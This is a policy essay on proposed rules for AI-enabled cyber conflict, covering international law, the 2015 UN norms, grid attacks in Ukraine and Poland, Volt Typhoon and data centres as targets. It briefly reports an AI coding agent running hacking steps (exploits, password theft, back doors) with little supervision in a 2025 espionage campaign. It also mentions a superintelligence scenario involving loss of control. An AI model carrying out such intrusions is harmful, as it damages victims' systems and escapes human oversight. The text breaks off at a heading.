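# Minimum rules for AI-enabled cyber conflict: civilian infrastructure, self-propagating software, proxy hackers, investigation and model security

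## The five proposed rules and the law they build on

A cyber operation is an intrusion into someone else's computers to copy or alter what is on them, or to stop them from working. States have run such operations for decades, mostly to spy. Some have also cut off electricity, wiped data or wrecked machinery. No worldwide treaty specifically governs cyber operations between states. Governments have argued at the United Nations since the late 1990s about how existing law applies and whether they need new law.

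The minimum rules are one proposed answer: five limits, few enough that rival states might accept them and that outsiders might notice a breach. Lawyers, companies and research institutes have put them forward in different combinations. The proposals have gained urgency since AI systems began to carry out attacks with little human help, as they did in a Chinese espionage campaign in 2025. In plain words, the rules are these:

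1. In peacetime, states do not attack critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would harm the public, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and telecommunications. A stricter version also forbids pre-positioning, which is gaining and keeping hidden access to a system so as to be able to disrupt it later.
2. Nobody releases self-propagating software, meaning code that copies itself to new machines without a person directing each step, unless they can limit where it goes and can stop it.
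3. States do not shelter proxies: criminal groups, companies or volunteers that attack other countries on a government's behalf or with its tolerance.
4. After a serious incident, an investigator who belongs to neither side establishes what happened.
5. Developers of high-risk AI models meet security and safety standards. They test what a model can do, restrict harmful uses and guard the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and can remove its safeguards.

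The first four concern things that states and criminals were doing well before modern AI. Only the fifth is about AI as such.

### What AI changes

AI affects the four older rules through AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Before agents, an attack needed skilled people at nearly every stage. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, writing in *Foreign Affairs* (*Cyberwar's New Frontier*, 2026), describe months of reconnaissance, then a long, quiet effort to keep access while weighing its benefits against the risk of exposure. That trade-off restrained even the most aggressive states, and agents weaken the restraint. They can already do in minutes what takes an expert hours. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects states to use them for continuous operations against many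 targets at once, and less skilled attackers to gain abilities they could not have built themselves. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) explains why this matters: cyber weapons have mostly stayed tactical, partly because attackers could not assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Authorship and accountability also become much harder to trace when machines act in large numbers for a few people, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out.

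How far this favours attackers is disputed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term openings for attackers but a long-term advantage for defenders, since the two sides compete constantly and both can automate. The case for minimum rules holds even if that prediction is right. An article at Just Security notes that regional utilities, healthcare providers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software already struggle to keep up with good defensive practice. A defensive advantage could therefore reach a small hospital too late to protect its patients. I would give speed less weight than the article's point about restraint, which is that cyber operations between rival states have rarely escalated, in part because human operators calibrated them.

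### The law already in force

Stuff (2023) reported a clear international consensus that the laws of war apply online. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) finds that the prevailing view among states is that existing law, including the UN Charter, also governs AI in warfare. How these pre-digital rules apply is disputed, and Sari (2025), in *War and Law in a Digital World*, warns that without agreement on this, legal argument may itself become an extension of the conflict.

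The starting point is sovereignty, which gives each state authority over its own territory and bars other states from exercising power there without its consent. The best-known attempt to apply this principle to computers is the International Group of Experts' *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, which is scholarly and not binding. Its first edition sets out ninety-five rules, each with commentary recording the experts' disagreements. Under the second edition, an agent who enters another country and plants malware there from a USB stick violates that country's sovereignty. The law is less clear on remote intrusion. The British government has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is not in itself a rule that a cyber operation can break, while France takes the opposite view. Spying complicates matters further, because the Tallinn experts agreed that customary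 international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, does not prohibit espionage as such.

Non-intervention is a narrower rule that forbids one state from coercing another in matters the other may decide freely, such as who governs it. The standard cyber example is altering an election's vote count. Secretly copying a ministry's email is unfriendly, but it usually falls outside the rule because it involves no coercion.

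The ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which also covers threats of force, stands above both. An "armed attack" is graver still and gives the victim a right of self-defence under Article 51. Governments that have published a view mostly judge cyber operations by their consequences, so an operation that wrecks a turbine may count as force, as a bombing would. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the European technology policy institute Interface, treats physical destruction by cyber means as a potential use of force, and hidden access to a power grid as a potential threat of it. Most operations stay well below that level, which is a large part of their appeal.

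Once an armed conflict exists, international humanitarian law (IHL) applies. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, to refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to take precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross has held for twenty years that IHL limits cyber operations in war. Its *Même les cyberguerres ont des limites* (2025) restates this position while acknowledging continued debate at the UN about how the rules apply. IHL does not apply in peacetime. Somewhat oddly, the rules for switching off a power station are therefore less detailed in peace than in war, because only the general law described above applies and it does not mention power stations.

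The law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, determines who answers for a breach. Broadly, a state is responsible if an act breaks an obligation the state owes and counts as the state's own act, a requirement known as legal attribution. The acts of soldiers and intelligence officers count automatically. Those of private hackers generally count only if the hackers acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Technical attribution, which means establishing which people or systems carried out the operation, may still leave this legal link unproven. The gap matters in practice because hackers acting on a foreign government's orders regularly carry out large attacks, according to Evgeni Moyakine, a legal scholar whose work features in Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Staten ter verantwoording roepen voor cyberaanvallen?* (2026).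 A responsible state must stop the breach and repair the damage, and the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply.

A state can also be at fault for what it fails to prevent. Due diligence is the duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to harm other states. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) traces this duty to the Trail Smelter arbitration, which concerned fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. The paper treats a duty to monitor as part of due diligence. The United States and Israel, among others, have declined to accept due diligence as a binding rule for cyberspace.

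### The eleven UN norms of 2015

In 2015 a group of experts from twenty governments, the American, Russian and Chinese among them, agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. A norm in this sense is a political commitment. A state that ignores one may lose face, but it has not broken the law unless a legal obligation happens to cover the same conduct. In brief, states should:

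- (a) cooperate to make the use of information technology more stable and to prevent harmful practices;
- (b) consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences;
- (c) not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts by digital means;
- (d) exchange information and help one another against criminal and terrorist uses;
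- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not conduct or knowingly support operations, contrary to their legal obligations, that intentionally damage or impair critical infrastructure;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure comes under attack;
- (i) take reasonable steps to secure supply chains, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
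- (j) encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies;
- (k) not harm the official emergency teams that respond to other countries' computer incidents, nor use their own teams for attacks.

These norms are still the framework for diplomatic talks, which moved in 2026 to the Global Mechanism. The UN's disarmament research institute describes this UN forum as permanent and open (UNIDIR, 2026). The norms are also becoming a template for other fields. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) examines what they offer to talks on military AI.

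Norm (f) covers only intentional damage, and only where the operation already violates international law, so a government that thinks its operation is lawful can also think it complies with the norm. States also disagree about what counts as critical infrastructure. Interface observes that each government draws up its own list, and that some keep theirs secret. For cybersecurity purposes, German law designates only some hospitals as critical. On a literal reading, disabling a smaller German hospital might therefore not violate norm (f), even if patients died.

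| Proposed rule | Nearest UN norms | What states have already accepted | What the rule would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peacetime attacks on civilian infrastructure | (f), with (g) and (h) | No intentional damage to critical infrastructure where it breaches international law | A ban without those conditions and, in the stricter version, a ban on pre-positioning |
| Containment of self-propagating software | (i), loosely | An effort to prevent the spread of malicious tools | A duty on whoever releases the code to keep it under control |
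| No shelter for proxies | (c), with (d) and (h) | No knowing use of territory for wrongful acts | A firmer duty to act against groups a state tolerates |
| Independent investigation | (b) | A careful look at all relevant information | An investigator from outside both governments |
| Standards for high-risk AI models | (i) and (j), loosely | Limits on the spread of tools; responsible reporting of flaws | Duties to test models, restrict their misuse and protect their weights |

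By this reckoning, the fifth rule, on model security, is entirely new. The fourth, on investigation, is new in creating an institution. Under norm (b), governments are already expected to think before they accuse, but each makes that assessment itself. The containment rule is new for peacetime, although IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks during armed conflict. The other two would mostly tighten promises that states have already made, which should make them easier to accept. But if governments did not keep the 2015 promises, it is not clear that they would keep stricter ones.

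### Why a short list

The simplest argument for few rules is that a full treaty looks out of reach. States that cannot agree on whether sovereignty is a rule are unlikely to agree on a code for all cyber operations below the level of war. The leading powers will not give up AI tools either. Kraprayoon and Shaun Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, point to the American cyber strategy of March 2026, which pledges to promote agentic AI for network defence "and disruption". A government that has just made that pledge is very unlikely to sign a general ban on AI in cyber operations, but it might accept that certain targets are off limits.

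Interface offers a more practical argument. By its count, an American planner may have to read about 40 pages of Air Force doctrine, 100 of joint doctrine, almost another 100 on targeting, and 50 more if NATO is involved. That much text does not help someone decide during a live operation whether to stop. Interface holds that useful guidelines must have at least two of three qualities: being specific, binding or global. The UN norms are global, but they are not binding and most are not specific. Norm (k) is a partial exception, and Interface counts it among the most usable, presumably because an emergency response team is much easier to identify than "critical infrastructure".

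That exception also shows the weak point in the case for brevity, because norm (f) is short but still vague. Precise wording would make the five rules workable, but it also tends to make them longer. A ban on attacking hospitals, for example, needs to define "hospital" and "attack" and say what happens when a hospital shares a network with a ministry.

Interface lists seven "red flags", signs that an operation has become irresponsible and deserves a firm response. The five minimum rules do not directly cover several of these, including interference in elections and leadership contests, widespread psychological harm, and preparation of the military battlefield. Election interference is a serious omission, but it may also be the subject on which governments with very different political systems are least able to agree, so a list that included it might attract fewer signatures. *Changing role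 of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict* proposes another approach, in which norms are applied in tiers and participants beyond governments are included.

### How the proposals developed

The early proposals borrowed their language from the Geneva Conventions. ITPro's *Cyber war needs 'rules of engagement'* reported that in 2011 the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank, prepared a draft for the Munich Security Conference on "rendering the Geneva and Hague conventions in cyber space". In it, the institute described weapons with "wild viral behaviours" that do not discriminate between targets, conceded that separating civilian from military systems would be difficult, and doubted whether a simple division between war and peace suits conflict on the internet. Frank Coggrave, a manager at a security software firm, asked in the same article how anyone would know that a state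 had sponsored an attack, which is still the main objection fifteen years later.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, moved the emphasis to peacetime in 2017, when he spoke of a new arms race and called for a Digital Geneva Convention. *We All Carry Weapons In Our Pockets* (The Perspective, 2019) describes the project as a bridge between diplomacy and cyberwarfare. Smith wanted governments not to target technology companies, private firms or critical infrastructure, to report software flaws to vendors instead of hoarding them, and to keep any cyber weapons limited, precise and not reusable. He also wanted an independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was behind them. Microsoft had an obvious interest in protecting technology companies. Governments did not turn the plan into a treaty.

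A shorter list, based more closely on law, followed in October 2023, when two advisers to the Red Cross, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, published eight rules for civilian hackers in wartime and four obligations for states to restrain them. The rules and obligations restate IHL, so they are already law, but only in armed conflict. One of the eight rules prohibits hackers from using malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian systems alike.

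Interface's red flags of December 2025 apply to cyber operations that fall short of armed conflict. Red flag 5 is pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure. Interface accepts that an outsider often cannot tell espionage from preparation for sabotage, and concludes that the affected state should respond anyway. Red flag 7, loss of operational control, covers both worms without a reliable kill switch and hackers whom a government hires but does not properly supervise. The list is based on 34 interviews, a survey with 29 respondents and a two-day workshop. Its working group came largely from the alumni of a transatlantic forum and concentrated on Chinese state-backed campaigns. Beijing had no part in shaping the list, so its claim to be global is an aspiration.

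Rosen and Kraprayoon (2026) want governments to set clear responsibility for autonomous agents, and their institute's notice, IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, also calls for new international norms. Lara Translate's summary of their article, *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, describes a proposed deal between Washington and Beijing to rule out autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, along with duties to report major incidents and joint means of managing crises. Muggah (2026), in *When War Has No Front Lines*, argues that cyberwarfare makes society the battlefield and blurs the lines between war, peace and civilians. If he is right, rules that apply only once a war has begun will miss much of the harm.

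The table compares the proposals whose provisions are described above. A dash means that the proposal lists no such rule. For Rosen and Kraprayoon, it means that the summary by Lara Translate lists none.

| Proposal | Civilian infrastructure | Self-propagating software | Proxies | Investigation | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EastWest Institute, 2011 | In part: separating civilian from military systems | In part: concern about weapons that cannot discriminate | – | – | – |
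| Microsoft, 2017 | Yes | In part: weapons must be limited and precise | – | Yes: an independent body | – |
| Red Cross advisers, 2023 | Yes, in war | Yes, in war | In part: states must restrain civilian hackers | – | – |
| Interface, 2025 | Yes, including pre-positioning | Yes | In part: poorly supervised contractors and hackers | – | – |
| Rosen and Kraprayoon, 2026 | In part: autonomous attacks only | – | – | In part: incident reporting | – |

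Infrastructure appears in every row, but the protection differs. A ban limited to autonomous attacks would let a state black out a city as long as people carried out the attack, and an investigator would have to establish how much of the operation a machine had run before anyone could say whether the ban applied. Investigation has the least support of the four older rules, and only Microsoft proposed a standing investigator. The last column, model security, is empty. Smith's plan came closest, with a commitment to stop cyber weapons from spreading, but in 2017 that mainly meant attack code held by governments. Private companies hold model weights on their servers, so a rule to protect the weights would have to bind those companies as well as states.

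## Attacks on power grids and the proposed peacetime ban

The wording of an infrastructure ban matters a great deal for electricity, because states have caused blackouts by hacking and have secretly gained the means to cause more. Three cases raise most of the issues: the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016, the Chinese access to American utilities known as Volt Typhoon, and the attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025.

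### The Ukrainian blackouts

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. Months earlier, they had entered the companies' office networks through emailed documents carrying BlackEnergy malware and stolen the passwords that staff used to log in to the control systems remotely. On the afternoon of the attack, they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They also wiped computers, corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of the converters that link substations to control rooms, and flooded a call centre so that customers could not report the outage. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

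The attackers struck again on 17 December 2016, at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and cut power equal to roughly a fifth of the capital's consumption for just over an hour. This time much of the attack was automated. The malware, which researchers named Industroyer, could send commands directly to grid equipment without anyone moving a cursor. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect power lines from overload. If that had worked, restoring power by hand might have wrecked equipment and made the blackout much longer.

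Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the first blackout. Security researchers linked both attacks to a group they call Sandworm, mainly through its malware. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over these and other attacks. Moscow denies involvement. None of the six has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

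A peacetime ban on disrupting electricity would clearly cover both blackouts if they had happened in peacetime, but these best-known attacks on a power grid may not have. Russia had occupied Crimea since 2014 and was backing an armed rebellion in eastern Ukraine, and occupation is enough to bring IHL into force. Moscow could hardly have used that defence while denying that it was a party to the fighting, but another government might. A safer text would forbid such attacks at any time except where IHL permits them.

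Norm (f) had no visible effect. The General Assembly adopted its resolution on the 2015 norms on the day of the first blackout.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft disclosed Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese hackers had entered the networks of infrastructure operators in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The campaign has caused no known outage. In February 2024 American security agencies and their partners in four allied countries reported that the hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers stayed in the network of one small public utility, in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. They mostly used administrative tools already installed on the machines, which leaves little for antivirus software to find, and sent their traffic through hijacked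 routers in homes and small offices.

The agencies blamed the Chinese state and judged with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. The evidence for that purpose is circumstantial. A water utility has few secrets that would justify five years of spying. The intruders collected diagrams and manuals for control equipment, stole passwords, and otherwise kept quiet. Guam has American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. China denies the accusation, and one of its government agencies has called Volt Typhoon an American invention. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an admission.

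A ban that covered only disruption would not have applied to this campaign, because the hackers didn't disrupt anything. The stricter version would cover it, but a complaint would depend on inferring what the hackers meant to do later.

### Poland, December 2025

The Polish case began like Volt Typhoon and ended more like the Ukrainian one. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, the main target was a large combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. Between March and July 2025, an intruder explored the plant's network, captured screenshots, and copied the entire database of user accounts. The intruder also took an interest in computers with "scada" in their names, a term for software that supervises industrial equipment. A second intrusion followed late in the year. CERT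 Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both, though the pattern suggested a single patient actor.

On 29 December, during cold, snowy weather, the attackers tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, on the plant's computers. Security software blocked it, and the heat stayed on. The same day they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. Many devices behind the firewalls still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware that made controllers restart endlessly, deleted system files, and reset other equipment to unreachable addresses. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attackers also hit a manufacturing company, apparently because the opportunity arose.

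In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed one more target, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers got in through a private mobile network, a closed service that connects a utility's remote devices, because a configuration error let any device on it communicate with any other. They shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff reacted quickly, so the outage was short and the heat supply continued. The error is common in Poland and, as far as CERT Polska knows, in other countries too.

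Investigators disagreed about which hackers were responsible. CERT Polska relied on the hacked servers and routers the attackers used, whose traffic largely matched that of a group called Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reported that experts link this group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, and that the security companies ESET and Dragos had blamed a different group with moderate confidence. ESET named Sandworm, which is part of the GRU. CERT Polska also saw some resemblance to Sandworm's tools, but too little to settle who was responsible. Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16 in July 2026, and coordinated sanctions followed (CNA, *EU, UK hit Russia with joint sanctions over cyber attacks*, 2026). The disagreement made little difference to legal attribution, since the FSB and the GRU are both organs of the Russian state.

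B.T.'s *EU og Storbritannien giver Rusland ansvar for cyberangreb i Europa* (2026) quotes a British statement that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in midwinter. However, CERT Polska's figure of almost half a million refers to heating customers, and the agency found that losing all 30 wind and solar farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The threat was serious, but the technical findings are better evidence of a possible loss of heating on that scale than of a possible blackout.

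AI played a documented but small part. CERT Polska judged that a large language model had probably written most of LazyWiper, one of two wipers in the campaign. The script had no distinctive features, so investigators could not use it to identify its makers. If AI-written code becomes common, investigators will learn less from similarities between new malware and old, which were one of the main clues in the Ukrainian cases.

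The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 used AI much more. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), the attackers had Anthropic's Claude Code find weaknesses, write code to exploit them, collect passwords and install back doors, with little human supervision. Their targets included financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Nothing stopped working, so a ban on disruption would not cover the campaign. A ban on pre-positioning might cover it, depending on what the back doors were for.

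### What the ban would have to cover

A useful peacetime ban on attacking another state's critical infrastructure has to cover attempts, as well as damage to control equipment that doesn't interrupt service. If the ban covered only disruption, Russia could answer that almost nothing was disrupted in Poland, because the heat stayed on, the wind farms kept running, and one turbine stopped briefly. An attacker would then escape blame because the victim had good security software.

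Small sites also pose a problem for the ban. Attacks on thirty small generating sites had no significant effect on the Polish grid in December, but attacks on a few hundred might. If the ban covered only attacks above some threshold of harm, a state could stay below it at each site, and AI agents would make it easier to attack many sites at once. Covering every installation that supplies the public would be simpler, but it would make the hacking of a single solar farm an international matter. A shared list of sectors would at least narrow the disagreement over what is critical. The United States gave Russia a list of 16 such sectors in 2021.

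Pre-positioning is harder to define. The intrusion at the Polish heating plant differed from Volt Typhoon only in the destructive attack on 29 December 2025. That summer, an investigator at the plant would have found stolen passwords and signs of interest in industrial controls, which is roughly what investigators found in Volt Typhoon. Static Tundra's record would not have helped either. The group was known for its interest in energy companies and its ability to attack industrial devices, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before.

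A narrower rule would forbid hackers to alter or leave code in the systems that run physical equipment, without banning espionage in office networks. An investigator could check for violations without guessing at anyone's motives. The rule would cover corrupted firmware even before it did harm, but it would miss much of Volt Typhoon's activity, because the American agencies mainly described access to office networks from which the hackers could move into the control systems.

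Infrastructure that serves both civilians and the military is generally easier to protect in peacetime than in war. In war, IHL lets an enemy attack a power station that the military uses, under certain conditions. No such attack is lawful in peacetime, so the ban can protect the whole station, including the part that supplies a naval base. Pre-positioning makes this harder, because an officer who plants code in the station can say that he is preparing for a war in which attacking it might be legal.

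| Case | Known effect | Would a ban on disruption cover it? | Would a ban that includes pre-positioning cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to about six hours | Yes, unless Russia's occupation of Crimea takes it out of "peacetime" | Yes, with the same doubt |
| Ukraine, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's consumption lost for just over an hour | Yes, with the same doubt | Yes, with the same doubt |
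| Volt Typhoon | No known outage; access for at least five years in some networks | No | Yes, if others accept the American inference about its purpose |
| Poland, 2025 | Contact lost with at least 30 wind and solar farms; one turbine stopped briefly | Fully only if the ban includes attempts and damage to control equipment | Yes, possibly from the first intrusion in March |

### What changes when war begins

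In wartime, the limits that international humanitarian law (IHL) places on hacking a power grid depend largely on whether the operation counts as an "attack". The rules that protect civilian objects mostly restrict attacks, which the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A cyber operation that makes a boiler explode is clearly an attack, but one that only stops the boiler may not be. *Military objectives*, from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, notes particular disagreement over operations that only manipulate data.

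Most of the Tallinn experts counted a loss of function as damage if the repair meant replacing physical parts. France takes a broader view and considers an operation an attack if it stops the targeted system from doing its job, even temporarily. Israel requires physical damage. On the French view, the 2015 operation that cut power to 225,000 customers in Ukraine was an attack. On the Tallinn majority's view, opening the breakers would probably not count as damage by itself, because engineers closed them again. The ruined converters might count, because the companies had to replace them. This result is strange, since the purpose of the operation was to cut off households' power.

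Data raises a similar problem. IHL forbids attacks on civilian "objects", and most of the Tallinn experts thought that data was not an object because it is intangible. If they are right, erasing a country's land register might not break any targeting rule as long as the computers survived. This matters in practice. According to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, Russian hackers have used more than 15 types of wiper (malware that erases data) during the war in Ukraine.

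Military and legal specialists discussed two compromises on protecting data at a November 2025 workshop, which Klaudia Klonowska described for the Lieber Institute. Some experts separate the data that makes a system work, which would include an AI model, from the content it holds, such as training data. Others would protect only essential data, but that would lead to disputes over which data is essential and when it stops being so. Participants disagreed about whether AI changes the law. AI does make it riskier to leave the protection of data unsettled, because more services now depend on data that an attacker can delete or subtly corrupt.

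Civilians still have protection in war. Hospitals are specially protected, and an operation that foreseeably injures people counts as an attack whatever its technical means. Wiping the Polish plant's computers in wartime could therefore count as an attack if the attackers expected the cold to hurt people. But governments show little interest in settling the remaining legal questions. Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, predicted in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that states would keep affirming that IHL applies while declining to say how, because they value operations that degrade civilian services without physical destruction.

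The ICRC put the matter to governments in July 2026. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper for the UN's Global Mechanism, sets out six priorities:

1. **Essential services.** Cyber operations in recent wars have cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupted water, banking and transport. The ICRC wants states to discuss the limits that IHL sets on operations that cause no physical damage, and to help one another build resilience.
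2. **Hospitals and aid organisations.** States should reaffirm that they must respect and protect both. In 2022 intruders reached the ICRC's own records on missing people and detainees.
3. **Children.** Armed forces and groups recruit children through social media, and a child with a smartphone can take part in a cyber operation from home. States should spell out how the existing prohibitions apply online.
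4. **Civilian hackers.** Dozens of groups have joined wars between states since 2022, some of them attacking medical facilities and food production. States should stop hackers on their territory from violating IHL.
5. **Technology companies.** A company that serves an army may see its buildings and staff treated as targets. Where feasible, states should separate the systems their armed forces use from those that civilians depend on.
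6. **Artificial intelligence.** AI may make operations faster, larger and more autonomous, which raises the risk of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. States should consider whether existing law is enough or whether they need additional limits.

The ICRC's requests are cautious. It calls the loss of services one of the most important digital threats to civilians, but on non-physical damage it asks only for deeper discussions between governments. If Biller is right about states' motives, they would probably not accept more at present. The paper also covers only armed conflict, so its proposals would not have helped Poland.

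### AI data centres as a hard case

Data centres, which house the servers that run online services and train AI models, became targets in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on commercial data centres in military history. Banking and delivery apps failed, and service in the Emirates was still disrupted eleven days later, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

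In October, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six Russian data centres run by Yandex, the country's main internet company, disrupting payments, deliveries and cloud services. One of the three, in Sasovo, is said to house two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI models (Antoniuk 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (CEOBS 2026) conservatively estimates that there were 27 attacks in the year to 17 October. Russia also strikes data centres, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt 2026) examines both sides' legal justifications.

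These were physical attacks in wartime, but they show how the law treats data centres. A data centre is a civilian object until it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Storing military intelligence or running an army's AI system would be enough, but a contract between the owner and the armed forces would not be, unless the particular building serves them. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes aimed to "identify the role" of the centres in supporting the enemy, but Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish that role before striking.

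Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that a building with any qualifying military use is a military objective as a whole, so they do not count harm to the civilian servers inside when judging whether an attack is excessive. The ICRC holds that this harm does count. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* assesses the structure, the servers and the data separately. This distinction would be much more useful to a hacker, who can sometimes disable a single server, than to a drone pilot.

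Backup copies make it harder to weigh the military gain from attacking a data centre against the civilian harm. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* argues that a centre's status as a target should not depend on whether another centre holds the same data. Just Security largely agrees about status, but notes that destroying one of several copies gains the attacker less, and so may justify less civilian harm.

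The case for protecting data centres therefore depends partly on what the defending state does. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in wartime. The obvious step is to keep military work out of shared buildings. South Korea, for example, runs a separate data centre for its defence ministry, and when North Korean hackers attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. According to Just Security, Israel counters that large technology companies offer computing power that a state could not otherwise obtain.

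In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead treat the vulnerability of data centres as useful. They fear that the first state to build an AI far more capable than people could dominate all the others or lose control of the AI. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The three writers argue that if every state expects this, none will race for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

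A peacetime ban on attacking infrastructure would conflict with this plan in several ways. The threat of sabotage is credible only if states keep hidden access to one another's AI facilities, which is a form of pre-positioning. Carrying out the threat means sabotage in peacetime, perhaps of a power plant that also supplies a town. A rival would also have to judge from outside how close a project was to success, and if it overestimated, it would attack another country over a model that did not pose the feared danger.

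The two approaches agree that location matters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want large AI data centres built far from cities so that an attack would harm fewer civilians, and Klonowska and Schmitt's concern with location supports this. It would be safer for the ban to protect all large data centres than to compromise by exempting those that only train AI models, although this would mean giving up mutual assured AI malfunction as a peacetime policy. Outsiders can seldom tell which services a building hosts, so an exemption would give an attacker a ready excuse for hitting almost any large data centre. The Yandex centre in Sasovo shows that a company may also keep its training computers at a site whose loss interrupts ordinary services. The attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius in October 2026, which Lithuania's prime minister blamed on Russia, suggests that the danger is no longer confined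 to countries at war, even if the target was more likely Starlink satellite equipment, as CEOBS thinks.

### Would states give up their access?

The obvious objection to the stricter ban is that no major power would keep it. Biller describes pre-positioning in an adversary's networks as one of the main ways states now use cyber operations in war, and they usually gain that access long before the war starts. China and Russia do this, and the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had too, by placing code inside Russia's electricity grid, partly as a warning. President Trump denied it. The 2015 US-China accord covered commercial espionage but not pre-positioning.

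Military planners also have a serious argument against the stricter ban. In a war, switching off an enemy base's power for a day may kill fewer people than bombing the power station, but this is only possible if they have prepared for it in advance. A government might also sign the ban and keep preparing such attacks, expecting that anyone who found its hackers couldn't prove they were doing more than spying. States that complied would then lose an option that the others kept.

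This is a good reason to doubt the stricter ban, but only a weak objection to a ban on disruption alone. Disruption leaves wiped machines and idle turbines, so a victim does not have to prove what the attacker planned to do next. States have also limited the use of a weapon before agreeing to give it up. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, but many governments kept their stocks, and a treaty banning possession came only in 1993.

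Even the narrower ban would have helped legally in the Polish case. The British statement called the attack irresponsible, which is a political complaint. Britain does not treat sovereignty as a rule in itself, so it has fewer rules to invoke against an operation that largely failed. A binding ban that included attempts would have given Poland a specific breach to cite and a clearer basis for countermeasures. It might still not have deterred Moscow, which the 2015 norm did little to restrain.

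Volt Typhoon could continue under a ban that covers only disruption. Such a ban relies on defenders to find intruders before an order to attack arrives. The attackers in Poland had spent time in the plant's network before they ran the wiper, but AI agents may shorten that interval. If an agent can go from first access to damage in an afternoon, a state has less need to hold access for years, which might make a ban on pre-positioning easier to accept. Defenders would also have much less time to notice an intrusion.

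## NotPetya and limits on software that spreads by itself

The hackers who attacked Poland's energy sites chose their targets, but a worm, which is software that copies itself from machine to machine, can reach computers that its makers never thought about. The most costly worm so far is NotPetya. American prosecutors say officers of Russia's GRU released it in Ukraine in 2017, which Russia denies.

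### How NotPetya left Ukraine

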